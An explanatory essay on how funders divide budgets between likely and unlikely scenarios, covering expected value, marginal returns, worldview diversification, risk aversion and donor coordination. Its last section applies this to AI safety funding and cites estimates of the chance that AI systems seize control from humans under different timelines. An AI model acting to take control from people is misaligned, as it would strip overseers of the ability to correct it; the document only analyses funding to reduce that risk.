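# Funding Work on Scenarios a Funder Thinks Unlikely: Portfolio and Value-of-Information Arguments

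## What does it mean to fund work on an unlikely scenario?

Charitable foundations, government agencies and private donors sometimes pay for work that will be useful only in a future they think unlikely. Suppose a foundation wants to protect the harvests of small farmers in a river valley. It expects the valley to grow drier over the next twenty years, but sees a 10% chance that it will grow wetter and flood instead. So far it has spent $9 million on irrigation. A plant breeder now asks for $1 million to develop a rice variety that survives under water, which will help nobody if the valley dries out. Should the foundation pay?

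The dry valley and the wet valley are scenarios, meaning ways the future might go that affect the value of a grant. A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person or institution gives to a claim, and the foundation's credence in the wet scenario is 10%. A set of scenarios need not include credences. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, describes five futures for artificial intelligence but does not assess how likely they are. The five also overlap, since the real future may mix several of them. A planner can test a policy against each future without ranking them, but a funder with a fixed budget has to weigh them, because any division of the money implies a judgement about how much each scenario counts. To do the arithmetic, the funder has to define scenarios that exclude one another and supply the credences itself.

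It also needs the conditional payoff of the grant, which is the good the grant does if its scenario happens. Say the rice would save the harvests of 4,000 families in a wet valley. The grant's expected value is this payoff multiplied by the credence, 0.1 × 4,000, or 400 families. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the general rule, which is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

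The foundation could instead spend the $1 million on more irrigation. Because the canals already reach the best land, this would save only 300 more families if the valley dries. That 300 is the marginal return, the extra good the next sum of money does given what the foundation already spends. Multiplied by the 0.9 credence that the valley will dry, it comes to an expected 270 families, fewer than the 400 expected from the rice. If the foundation used the average return instead, it would wrongly turn the breeder down. The first $9 million will save 9,000 families in a dry valley, or 1,000 per million, which would put the expected return on another $1 million of irrigation at 900.

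An allocation depends on the payoffs as well as the credence. If the credence stays at 10% but the payoff of the rice falls to 2,000 families, irrigation has the higher expected payoff, at 270 families to 200. At odds of nine to one against, the rice has to do more than nine times as much good in its own scenario as the next $1 million of irrigation does in the other, which here means more than 2,700 families.

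For the same reason, it is a mistake to fund only the work that suits the most likely scenario. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case about a doctor with three drugs for a skin complaint. One relieves the complaint without curing it. Of the other two, one cures it completely and the other kills the patient, and the doctor cannot tell which is which. If relief is worth 90, a cure 100 and death −100, the first drug has an expected value of 90 and each of the others has an expected value of 0. She should prescribe the first drug, even though it is certain not to be the best. A divided budget is often similar. It may be the right choice even though, whichever way the rain goes, some of the money would have been better spent elsewhere.

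A funder can estimate how much a grant would achieve in a scenario separately from how likely that scenario is. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, does this for work to make advanced AI go well. It compares futures in which machines fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and estimates how much good extra work would do in each, which it calls leverage. For reducing the risk that AI systems seize control, Forethought finds that researchers who can start at once plausibly have the most leverage if the earliest date is right, while funders probably have more if the middle one is, because large sums take time to spend well. Two people who agree on the probability of each date could therefore reasonably focus on different ones.

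### Three meanings of "unlikely"

In the valley example, the funder's doubt is about the rain. Funders also call a grant a long shot when they doubt its method or the moral view that makes it look worthwhile.

One large American funder has met all of these. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, has helped its founding donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* describes an early grant that paid the economist Robin Hanson to analyse a class of futures. The funder did not think these futures were necessarily the most likely, so the grant resembles the rice example.

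Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* is about doubt over whether a method will work. It treats a $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths and a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing as equally promising. In 2017 the funder began supporting David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which wanted to design proteins using then-unproven machine-learning methods; the resulting tools helped earn Baker a Nobel Prize in 2024. It has also funded gene drives, a genetic technique aimed at malaria, where the improbable part was the technique rather than the disease. That funding has advanced the science but has not yet saved lives.

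An expected-value calculation multiplies the chance that the scenario happens by the chance that the method works, so doubt about either lowers the result in the same way. If the breeder has only an even chance of producing a rice that works, the expected benefit falls from 400 families to 200, and the foundation should build canals instead. Across many grants, though, the two kinds of doubt have different effects. Ten unproven methods tend to fail for separate reasons, so a funder can hope that one success will make up for nine failures, and it can check its forecasts against results as they come in. Ten grants for a wet valley all fail if the valley dries out. The dry valley would not show that 10% was a bad estimate, since things with a 10% chance usually don't happen.

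A moral view that may be wrong is a harder case. Suppose the foundation's board begins to wonder whether it should be helping the valley's farm animals instead of its families. Neither the weather nor a field trial will settle that question. The payoffs are also harder to compare. In both the wet and dry scenarios, the foundation was counting families with a harvest, so it could multiply that number by each scenario's probability and compare the results. To compare those results with a reduction in animal suffering, it would first need an exchange rate between the two.

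Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who can save five people by killing one, and who divides their credence evenly between utilitarianism, which counts the lives, and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. To calculate an expected value, this person has to know whether four extra deaths on the first theory are worse than a forbidden killing on the second. It is unclear what would make either answer true. If two theories share a value, such as human welfare, that value may serve as a common measure, but utilitarian and Kantian theories have no obvious shared value. Another proposal is to rescale the theories so that their ratings of all possible options have the same variance, but this requires weighting infinitely many options, and nobody has shown that any way of doing so isn't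 arbitrary. Following only the theory one finds most credible avoids the comparison, but it would mean, for example, accepting a very slight human benefit despite a 49% credence that the act does massive harm to animals.

### Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving responds to this difficulty by dividing its money among several worldviews. Its *Worldview Diversification* defines a worldview as an overarching set of assumptions about what matters morally and how change happens. Four currently guide its work. Global Health and Wellbeing prioritises measurable gains, often for some of the world's poorest people, and Global Catastrophic Risk prioritises preventing improbable disasters of extraordinary scale. Scientific and Technological Progress prioritises improvements in discovery that compound over time, and the Animal-Inclusive worldview extends moral concern to other species. A single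 grant, such as one for a pandemic detector, can be unlikely in every sense at once, because the pandemic may not come, the detector may not work, and the funder may be mistaken in the weight it gives future generations.

Coefficient Giving also makes the case against its own policy. With perfect information, a funder might find that one worldview offers far better opportunities than the others. It should then put all its money there, just as an investor who knew which share would do best would buy only that one. Philanthropists also lack the investor's usual reason to hedge, because philanthropy has no equivalent of going bankrupt. A funder should therefore aim for the greatest expected impact and accept that it may turn out to have been wrong. This means any case for spreading charitable money has to rest on something other than lowering risk, the most familiar reason for holding a portfolio.

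Coefficient Giving's approach rests mainly on the claim that the worldviews share no common scale. They disagree about what matters as well as how much it matters. Alexander Berger, the organisation's chief executive, writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that well-studied health programmes can save a life for around $5,000, while a single dollar can avert ten years of animal suffering. The $5,000 that saves one person could therefore avert 50,000 years of animal suffering. On a single scale, a funder who thinks a year of that suffering is at all similar in value to a year of human life would give everything to animals, while one who thinks no amount of it could compare would give them nothing. Coefficient Giving tries to use shared units within an area, where it can compare like with like, but it sets budgets between the broadest areas more by the weight it gives each worldview.

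Coefficient Giving argues that more research would not remove the problem, because thoughtful people with the same evidence can still disagree about values. It concedes that the claim about scales is controversial and that a budget divided this way will not do the most good by any single standard.

Coefficient Giving's argument from diminishing returns doesn't depend on this philosophy. Each worldview offers a limited number of excellent grants. A funder that put everything into one worldview would pay for weak projects there while strong ones elsewhere went unfunded, so dividing the money can do more good even if a common scale exists. Coefficient Giving says this holds when diminishing returns set in faster than its "confidence that one worldview is clearly superior", but this cannot be quite the right test because it compares a rate with a degree of belief. The right test is whether the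 next dollar in the favoured worldview still does more expected good than the first dollar in another. For small donors it usually does, and Coefficient Giving accepts that they may sensibly choose one area.

A defensible common scale for comparing worldviews would defeat the first argument but not the second. If one worldview then came out a thousand times better on that scale, the second argument would probably fail too.

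Sempere (2023) describes another problem with fixed budgets in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*. In an invented example, a funder gives health and animals $10 million each every year. In the first year, another $1 million for health would save 200 lives, while the last $1 million for animals spares a million hens. In the second year, the last $1 million for health saves 100 lives, while another $1 million for animals would spare two million hens. Moving $1 million from animals to health in the first year and back in the second would have saved 100 more lives and spared a million more hens overall. Coefficient Giving accepts a loss by any single standard, but the fixed budgets in this example cause a loss by both standards at once, which is much harder to accept.

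Sempere would prefer to estimate the relative value of different causes and even out marginal returns between them, though he concedes that these estimates are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. He considers trading between worldviews a hack, but a trade would fix this fault without a common scale, since each side can judge the exchange by its own values. The objection is a stronger argument against rigid annual budgets than against diversification.

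Another challenge is that the disagreement may not be mainly moral. Chappell (2024), in *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking*, argues that the worldviews differ largely over how far to trust explicit estimates of expected value, and how much further good comes from improving human lives. He thinks it is more reasonable to be uncertain about these largely empirical questions than about whether animals or future people count. Readers replied that many donors value saving human lives for its own sake, which brings a moral question back in. Still, Coefficient Giving's definition of a worldview mixes moral assumptions with factual ones, and a funder can separate them. It can give the factual part a credence and treat it like the rain in the valley, which leaves a smaller part that does lack a scale.

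### How much money is the argument for?

A funder who agrees to support work on an unlikely scenario may have accepted any of three conclusions, which people often confuse. The weakest is that the scenario should get some money. Out of a new budget of $10 million, the foundation might put $300,000 into flood-tolerant rice. A stronger conclusion is that the scenario should get more than a share equal to its probability. If the foundation's credence is 10%, that share is $1 million, and it might give $2 million instead. The strongest is that the scenario should get most of the money.

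These need different evidence. To give something, the foundation need only believe that the first few hundred thousand dollars for a wet valley do more expected good than the last few hundred thousand for a dry one. To give more than 10%, it needs an advantage that its credence doesn't account for, such as a larger payoff or an absence of other funders. The 10% is itself only a convention, because matching shares to credences is the best policy only if returns diminish in a particular way. To give most of the money, the foundation has to believe that the advantage will remain after it has spent millions on the wet scenario, and the merits of the breeder's first proposal are poor evidence of that. Coefficient Giving's arguments support putting substantial money behind several worldviews, but it doesn't claim a precise formula for the shares.

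Two arguments are often made for funding work on unlikely scenarios. The first, the portfolio argument, is that spending on each scenario has diminishing returns, so after enough spending on the likely scenario, the next dollar may do more expected good in the unlikely one. This argument depends on how much the funder and others already spend, and it can justify a small amount of spending on the unlikely scenario but not a large one.

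The value-of-information argument is that a funder can learn from a small exploratory grant whether a much larger one is warranted. The small grant's value depends on how much it is likely to improve that later decision. The argument can justify a grant that would do little direct good, provided that some possible finding would change what the funder does next.

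## How should a budget be divided between likely and unlikely scenarios?

So far the foundation has compared one grant with another. To divide a whole budget, it has to make the same comparison for each successive dollar and count other funders' spending as well as its own. Suppose it now works across a large region where other funders spend $90 million preparing farms for drier weather and $2 million preparing them for floods. The foundation has $8 million to add and still gives the wet scenario a 10% chance.

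### The allocation rule

For each scenario, let p be the foundation's credence, a what others spend, x what the foundation adds, and f(a + x) the good that the combined spending does if the scenario comes about. The foundation wants to make

p₁f₁(a₁ + x₁) + p₂f₂(a₂ + x₂)

as large as possible. The two x's have to add up to its budget, and neither can be negative, because it can't take back money that others have given. With more scenarios there are more terms.

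The next dollar spent on a scenario raises this total by p × f′(a + x), where f′ is the marginal return. If that product is higher for floods than for drought, the foundation does more good by moving a dollar from drought to floods. When returns diminish, each move narrows the gap. The best division makes p × f′ equal across the scenarios the foundation funds and no higher in any scenario it leaves out.

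To calculate the split, the foundation has to choose a shape for f. Suppose the stakes are equal, meaning that the same total spending would do the same good in either scenario, and returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. Then f(y) is the natural logarithm of y, with slope 1/y. The marginal value of drought work is 0.9/90, or 0.01, and the marginal value of flood work is 0.1/2, or 0.05. A dollar for floods therefore does five times as much expected good, even though floods are one-ninth as likely as drought. The marginal value of flood work falls as the foundation adds money, reaching 0.01 when total flood spending is $10 million. Reaching that total takes the foundation's whole $8 million and leaves the field's spending split 90 to 10 between drought and floods.

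That final ratio matches the credences, as it always will with logarithmic returns and equal stakes, but it is the ratio of everyone's spending, not the foundation's own. If the foundation had split its $8 million nine to one, the expected gain would have been 0.103 on this scale, compared with 0.161 for giving it all to floods.

The foundation would start funding flood work once its credence p rose above about 2.2% (2/92), the point at which p/2 equals (1 − p)/90. At a credence of 5%, it would give $3 million to floods and $5 million to drought. At 10%, it would give all $8 million to floods. But if other funders were already spending $90 million on drought and $10 million on floods, a foundation with the same 10% credence would split its new money nine to one, and floods would get only $800,000.

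The split also depends on how much money the foundation has. With $18 million, it would spend the first $8 million and a tenth of the rest on floods, so floods would get half its money. With $108 million, the same rule would give floods a sixth.

The figure for a has to include everything others will have spent by the time the work matters. If a government is about to put $20 million into flood preparation, the marginal value of flood work drops to 0.1/22, or 0.0045, and the foundation should spend its $8 million on drought. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applied the same rule to risks from AI, comparing scenarios in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years with scenarios in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. He used estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates made the early scenario 0.22 times as likely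 as the later one, but they expected the later problem to receive ten times as much work before anyone needed the solution, and they judged present work 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem. Multiplying the three figures gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the less likely scenario was about three times as valuable. The estimates are now out of date, and they were rough even then (the tenfold figure was the middle of a range from 1.4 to 30).

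### How fast do returns diminish?

Logarithmic returns simplify the calculation, but the assumption needs separate support, which Cotton-Barratt has also tried to provide in a series of essays on research funding. He starts with a problem of unknown cost that researchers either solve or don't. If the cost is as likely to fall between $1 million and $2 million as between $2 million and $4 million, or between $4 million and $8 million, then each doubling of the budget adds the same chance of success. He argues that a field made up of many such problems will behave similarly, and points to American drug approvals, which have accumulated at a roughly steady rate while research spending grew exponentially. He expects returns to be higher than the logarithm predicts early in a field's life and lower near its end.

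Trammell (2023), in *Against much financial risk tolerance*, replies that this argument assumes its conclusion. Someone who spread their uncertainty evenly over a different scale would get a different curve. Even if the number of solved problems grows logarithmically, the good that the solutions do may not be proportional to their number.

Which curve is right matters a great deal. A common family of curves makes the marginal return proportional to 1/y^η, where y is total spending and η (eta) measures the curvature. Returns are constant when η is 0 and logarithmic when it is 1. Open Philanthropy estimated η at 0.375 for the global health programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends, which means a 10% rise in spending lowers the marginal return by a little under 4%. Trammell notes that the estimate rests on GiveWell projections its authors would not defend. The following results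 use that figure and some others in the regional example.

| Curvature (η) | Best share of all spending for the 10% scenario | Break-even credence when others spend 90 and 2 | Where the $8 million goes at a credence of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0.3% | 19% | All to drought |
| 0.5 (square root) | 1.2% | 13% | All to drought |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 10% | 2.2% | All to floods |
| 2 | 25% | 0.05% | All to floods |

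The conclusion of the worked example reverses with the flattest of these curves, where η is 0.375. Others spend 1/45 as much on floods as on drought, but this makes a dollar spent on floods only about four times as productive as one spent on drought, which isn't enough to offset odds of nine to one.

An Open Philanthropy employee who commented on Trammell's post argued that returns diminish more slowly when a funder combines more places and causes, since money that has run out of good uses in one district can move to the next. So returns in a narrow field, such as flood preparation in one region, should diminish faster than returns across all of global health. But Cotton-Barratt cites a study that counted first-rate contributors to scientific fields and found a logarithmic pattern only in mature fields. The pattern was closer to a square root in young fields, and work on unlikely scenarios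 usually belongs to a young field. A foundation that gives a scenario a 10% chance therefore can't set its budget by assuming logarithmic returns, and should try to estimate what the next few million dollars would buy.

The logarithm is also unrealistic near zero. Its slope grows without limit as spending shrinks, so anyone who takes it literally has to give something to every scenario that nobody else funds, however far-fetched. A curve such as ln(1 + y), with y in millions, avoids this because even the first dollar has a limited return. If others spent $90 million on drought and nothing on floods, a foundation using that curve would fund flood work only if its credence in floods was above about 1.1%.

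### Constant returns and thresholds

If returns don't diminish, the foundation should give everything to the scenario where credence multiplied by payoff is highest. As with the rice and the canals, if the odds are nine to one against floods, flood work should get the money only if its payoff is more than nine times as large. Near that threshold, a modest change to one guess can move the whole budget, so a funder should be wary of assuming constant returns over large sums.

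Other projects, such as a flood barrier across a river, achieve nothing until they are complete. Suppose the foundation has $100 million, nobody else is spending, and preparing for each scenario costs $60 million. An even split would put $50 million into each and achieve nothing. The foundation has to pick one, and if the stakes are equal, it should pick drought.

At the even split, an extra dollar is worth nothing in either scenario. The two marginal values are equal, so the worst possible division satisfies the allocation rule. The rule is reliable only where returns diminish throughout, so where there are thresholds, the foundation has to compare complete plans.

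Thresholds also change how a funder should respond to other people's funding. Under diminishing returns, a scenario that nobody funds is attractive because the best opportunities are still open. But if a barrier costs $60 million and others have raised $50 million, the last $10 million secures the whole benefit, while $10 million for a barrier with no other backers does nothing. A funder making a small grant for an unlikely scenario should check that the grant is enough to finish something without further funding.

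Even when the funder doesn't know exactly where the threshold lies, concentrating the budget can be much better than splitting it evenly. If the cost is equally likely to be anything from $40 million to $80 million, $50 million has a one-in-four chance of being enough. Counting success in either scenario as 1, an even split has an expected value of 0.25, while spending $80 million on drought has an expected value of 0.9.

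### Risk aversion

The usual reason for holding a portfolio is a dislike of risk, which the arguments so far haven't relied on. In *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets*, Ozy and Scott (2014) debate whether that reason applies to charity. Ozy compares charities to shares. Nobody knows which will turn out to be fraudulent or mistaken, so a society should back several. Scott answers that this confuses an investor's fear of disaster with the fact that charities run out of cheap opportunities. He wouldn't accept a two-thirds chance of ten times his salary if it came with a one-third chance of starving. But suppose a health system saves 10,000 of the 100,000 people who catch a fatal disease each year. Scott would trade that for a two-thirds chance of saving them all and a one-third chance of saving none, because the hundred-thousandth life matters as much as the first.

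It is disputed whether a donor should be this relaxed about risk. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, considers a donor with $200 to give and two charities. Each charity does either 1 or 2 units of good per $100, with even chances. Giving $200 to either one, or $100 to both, has an expected value of 3, so a donor who maximises expected value has no reason to split. Buchak thinks a donor may reasonably give more weight to worse outcomes. One way to do this is to square the probability of each improvement over the worst outcome, so that an even chance counts as a quarter. Backing a single charity is then worth 2.5. Splitting is worth 2.625 if the charities' prospects are independent, and the full 3 if exactly one of them is certain to do 2 units per $100.

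Grants for rival scenarios are like that last case, because only one of the scenarios can happen. A cautious donor therefore has more to gain from spreading money across scenarios than from almost any other kind of diversification.

However, a donor who splits a budget out of caution may be protecting only their own record of doing good. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor, Mustafa, with $1,000 to give. He thinks a malaria charity is slightly more cost-effective than a deworming charity, but that each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Splitting his money could cut the chance that his giving achieves nothing to perhaps 25%. Greaves and colleagues point out that this does not reduce the risk to the people he wants to help, whose lives depend on far more than his $1,000.

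Donors who dislike risk to their own impact can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two donors each choose between a safe project that saves two lives but does some slight harm, and a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both donors avoid the risk and choose the safe project, together they save four lives and cause the harm twice. If both choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives and cause no harm.

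Buchak's donor can escape this objection by being cautious about the state of the world instead. But that kind of caution doesn't always favour a split. If everyone else is funding charity A, Buchak's cautious donor should give all $200 to charity B, to hedge donors' collective bet. The same donor should also favour a charity that does more good when things are already going badly, as insurance. In the regional example, both considerations could lead a cautious foundation to put its whole budget into floods. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, rejects even this kind of caution, arguing that people may be risk-averse on their own behalf but should maximise expected welfare when the welfare of others is at stake.

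### When correlation matters without risk aversion

A funder who cares only about expected good can often ignore whether its grants will succeed and fail together. If ten grants each have a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people, the expected total is 1,000 people saved, whether the grants are independent or all depend on the same event.

This changes when the grants can duplicate each other's work. Suppose the foundation pays for two flood-tolerant varieties of rice, each with an even chance of working, and farmers need only one. If the varieties fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one works is 75%. If both depend on the same unproven gene, it is 50%. The second grant adds 25 percentage points in the first case and nothing in the second, so even a foundation indifferent to risk should pay for a second variety that doesn't depend on the same gene.

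Correlation also matters when harm grows faster than its cause. In a discussion of the essay *Uncorrelated Bets*, a staff member at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, said its climate team looks for negatively correlated grants for this reason. The team might support both cutting emissions and removing carbon from the air, since each is worth more if the other fails. Suppose damage is the square of warming, warming starts at 3 degrees, and each of two programmes has an even chance of preventing 1 degree. Expected warming is 2 degrees however the programmes are correlated, but expected damage is 5 if they succeed or fail together, 4.5 if they are independent, and 4 if exactly one is sure to succeed.

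*Uncorrelated Bets* makes a broader claim, based on compounding. An investor who each year stakes everything on a share with a 95% chance of growing tenfold and a 5% chance of collapse will almost certainly be broke within a century, even though the bet looks excellent in any single year. One reader objected that most grants don't work this way, because the benefits go to the people they help and the funder can't stake them again. The objection seems right for flood-tolerant rice. The essay's argument is stronger for grants meant to build a funder's own resources, such as its reputation or the supply of people who can do the work.

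Donors' wealth can be correlated too. Christiano (2013), in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, observes that when one donor's investments fall by 10%, other donors' investments tend to fall as well, leaving less money for the causes they share. Trammell compares this to a billionaire who divides a fortune among 1,000 managers. No manager should gamble just because she handles a thousandth of the total, since the others hold the same shares and will lose when she does. For the foundation, this means *a* may differ between scenarios. If floods would also wreck the regional economy and local donors' wealth, money for flood relief will be scarce when people need it, so preparing in advance is worth more.

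### Should a small donor choose one scenario?

A donor too small to affect marginal returns has no reason to split a donation between charities. *The one charity theorem* gives a short proof. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range, so the good done by a small donation is roughly the sum of the amount each charity receives multiplied by that charity's marginal return. The donor maximises this sum by giving everything to the charity with the highest marginal return. A donor who is unsure which charity that is should still give everything to the one with the highest expected marginal return, because the expectation already accounts for the uncertainty.

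In the regional example, a donor who gave $80,000 to flood work would raise spending on it from $2 million to $2.08 million. The marginal value of flood work would fall from 0.05 to about 0.048, still far above the 0.01 for drought. So this donor should give the whole $80,000 to floods, despite being 90% confident that the region will dry out.

The proof assumes that the donation is small and the curve is smooth. Both conditions can fail for work on unlikely scenarios, where the only organisation may have just two staff. Tomasik (2013) argues that donors to large charities should not diversify but donors to small start-up charities should, partly because returns diminish quickly at that scale and partly because the donor can learn from several projects. EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* adds that donors may lose heart if their only charity disappoints them, and that active donors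 can get information from a charity more easily. These are reasons to give to a second charity, but hardly reasons to divide the money evenly. Snowden thinks the most persuasive reasons for splitting apply to large grant-making institutions rather than to typical individuals.

A different problem arises if many small donors reason alike. If 100 donors with $500,000 each see that only $2 million of the field's $92 million goes to floods, and all respond at once by giving everything to floods, flood spending jumps to $52 million. With logarithmic returns, it should be about $14 million of the new $142 million total, which the group would reach by giving about 24% of its money to floods. Scott suggests that each donor should give in the proportions they hope everyone else will use. Kaufman, in *Diversity In Giving* (2011), reports a friend's alternative, that donors choose partly at random.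 Here each donor could give everything to floods with a probability of 24%. Scott doubts that donors often need either remedy, since they give at different times and can look up how much a charity already has.

### When other funders move their money

The calculations so far treat other people's spending as fixed. In practice, other funders may respond to what the foundation does.

With logarithmic returns, funders whose credence in floods was 2.2% would choose a 90 to 2 split between drought and floods. Suppose the other funders believe this and rebalance whenever the totals change. When the foundation gives $8 million to floods, the flood total rises to $10 million. The other funders want it to be about $2.2 million, so they move their own $2 million to drought. The field ends with $92 million for drought and $8 million for floods, and the foundation has added $6 million to flood work rather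 than $8 million. By the foundation's own credence, the expected gain falls only from 0.161 to 0.158, because the displaced money still does some good.

If the foundation gives only $2 million to floods and $6 million to drought, the other funders withdraw nearly all of their flood money, and the total for floods settles at about $2.2 million, the same as if the foundation had given floods nothing. Warr's *Private provision of a public good, independent of income distribution* gives a similar result about taxes and voluntary giving. When several people pay voluntarily for something they all share, moving income between them doesn't change the total they provide, as long as the same people keep contributing. The foundation can raise flood spending above the level the others want only after they have no flood money left to withdraw, so displacement is least worrying in scenarios that nobody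 else funds.

It is also harmless when all the funders agree on the odds. Suppose the others shared the foundation's 10% credence in floods and were spending $90 million on drought and $10 million on floods. The foundation could give all $8 million to floods, and the others would shift $7.2 million from floods to drought. Total spending would end at the nine-to-one ratio everyone wanted.

Funders who anticipate each other's reactions have a reason to hide their plans. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other will pay, they can keep their own money for something else, so neither gains by being honest. If both hold out too long, the charity may go short.

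One remedy is for a large funder to commit to a fixed share of the gap. If a charity needs $10 million and the large funder promises half, another donor's $1 million adds $1 million this year. But if the unfilled part of the gap carries over, the charity needs $1 million less next year and the large funder's half shrinks by $500,000, so some of the displacement is only delayed. Another remedy is to set a budget that doesn't depend on gaps. A later note on GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) reports that Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, switched to this approach in 2016 for GiveWell's top charities. GiveWell also adjusts its own estimates for the chance that its grants will divert other funders' spending. In a 2024 exchange with readers, it called this a major source of uncertainty for one of its malaria programmes.

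Grants can attract money as well as displace it. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 paper includes a second model in which a research field's past work drives its growth, so a grant that makes a field 1% larger today leaves it 1% larger from then on. The value of extra work in that model depends on how much work has been done so far, not on how much will eventually be done. His colleagues' median estimate was that the later AI problem had received three times as much work as the early one, whereas they had expected the eventual ratio to be ten. With their probability ratio of 0.22, extra work on the early scenario was worth 0.66 times as much as work on the later one, instead of 3.3 times. Cotton-Barratt regarded the two models as opposite extremes and expected the truth to lie between them.

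## When can money do more good in the less likely scenario?

In the regional example the stakes were equal, so a dollar could do more for floods only because fewer people were paying for flood work. Scenarios usually differ in other ways too, and leverage covers all of these differences. If floods would drown people while drought would only shrink harvests, flood work might do more good per dollar even if many others were already funding it.

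People have developed this argument furthest for funders who are unsure when AI systems might become able to do all the research that goes into making better AI. Many people who work on AI safety expect very rapid progress after that point, and fear that AI systems could then seize control from humans. A funder might think that full automation of this research will probably come in the mid-2030s but could come by the end of 2027. It would then have to decide whether to pay for work that will matter only if the early date is right.

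### Why early dates might have more leverage

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* collects the usual reasons why money might do more good in scenarios where automation comes early. Few people will have had the chance to work on the problem by then, so each of them contributes more. Work on early scenarios is also easier to target. A funder can make a fair guess at which companies and governments will matter in 2027 and what their systems will look like, whereas research meant for 2045 may address the wrong kind of system. Early automation is probably more dangerous too, which leaves more risk to reduce.

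However, a later date gives people more time to gather resources and understand the problem. According to Forethought, the effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources in 2035 would be two to six times what they were in 2027. But growth also makes the field less neglected. If returns are logarithmic and a funder's savings grow as fast as the field's spending, the two effects cancel. For example, by 2035 the funder might have four times as much money, but each dollar would do a quarter as much good because the field would be four times as large. Growth favours the later date only if the funder's money grows faster than the field's spending, or if returns diminish more slowly than logarithmic returns do.

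The argument from danger can favour work on either early or late automation, because extra work does the most good when the outcome is most uncertain. Delaney mentions modelling this with a logistic curve, on which the effect of a little extra work is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success without it. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80% with early automation and 95% with late automation, extra work does about 3.4 times as much good in the early case (0.16 against 0.0475). If the chances are 5% and 50%, it does only about a fifth as much good in the early case as in the late one. Funders who agree that early automation is more dangerous can therefore favour the early case if they are optimistic and the late case if they are pessimistic. Delaney thinks the reasons for acting on earlier dates are slightly stronger overall, and suggests focusing on the date by which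 there is a 30% chance of automation.

### How good is the future that a grant would save?

In the January 2026 Forethought note, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor raise a point they thought others had neglected. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good, and how good it is may depend on the date.

Their three scenarios differ in more than the date. If full automation comes by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will probably have achieved it, in a world much like the present one, with little government spending on AI safety and no binding treaties. If it happens by 2035, AI at today's level will have had a decade to spread through the economy, and China may have caught up, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. In the two later scenarios, progress after automation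 would probably be slower, giving institutions more time to react.

The newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives a formula for the good that work does in any one of these scenarios:

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding a takeover, and K is the value of the future if there isn't one, on a scale where 0 is the value of a future under AI control and 1 is the best achievable. The subscript 0 means without the work and 1 means with it. The left term is the benefit of reducing takeover risk, and the right term is the benefit of improving the future if humans stay in charge. If P is 0.8 and K is 0.2, raising P by 0.01 adds 0.002 to the expected value of the future, while raising K by 0.01 adds 0.008. This comparison doesn't account for how far a given sum of money could raise each one.

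MacAskill and Taylor each estimated K₀ to compare work on takeover risk across dates. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible, and multiplied the chances of avoiding four obstacles to such a future. Each chance is conditional on avoiding a takeover and the obstacles listed before that one.

| Estimates by Taylor / MacAskill | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
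| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can strike bargains with people who hold other values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
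| Value of the future without a takeover | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor's figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.157 rather than 0.14, but 2035 still comes out best and 2045 worst.

Her estimates for the top row show why the middle date does well. In the 2027 scenario, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage and China 10%. She puts the risk that a handful of people take control at 22% under American dominance and about 50% under Chinese dominance. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%. By 2035, she expects slower progress and better preparation to have cut the risk under American dominance to 10%, which more than offsets the rise in China's chance of dominance to 30%. By 2045, China's chance is 50% and the total risk has risen again. Someone who expects the United States to keep its lead should therefore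 rate the late date more highly than she does.

MacAskill's estimates are much lower than Taylor's because he doubts that people with good enough values will hold power. This difference would matter to a funder comparing AI work with malaria work, but a funder choosing only between dates needs just the ratio between the two scenarios. A future saved in the 2035 scenario is worth 1.29 times as much as one saved in the 2027 scenario by Taylor's figures (0.27/0.21), and 1.54 times as much by MacAskill's.

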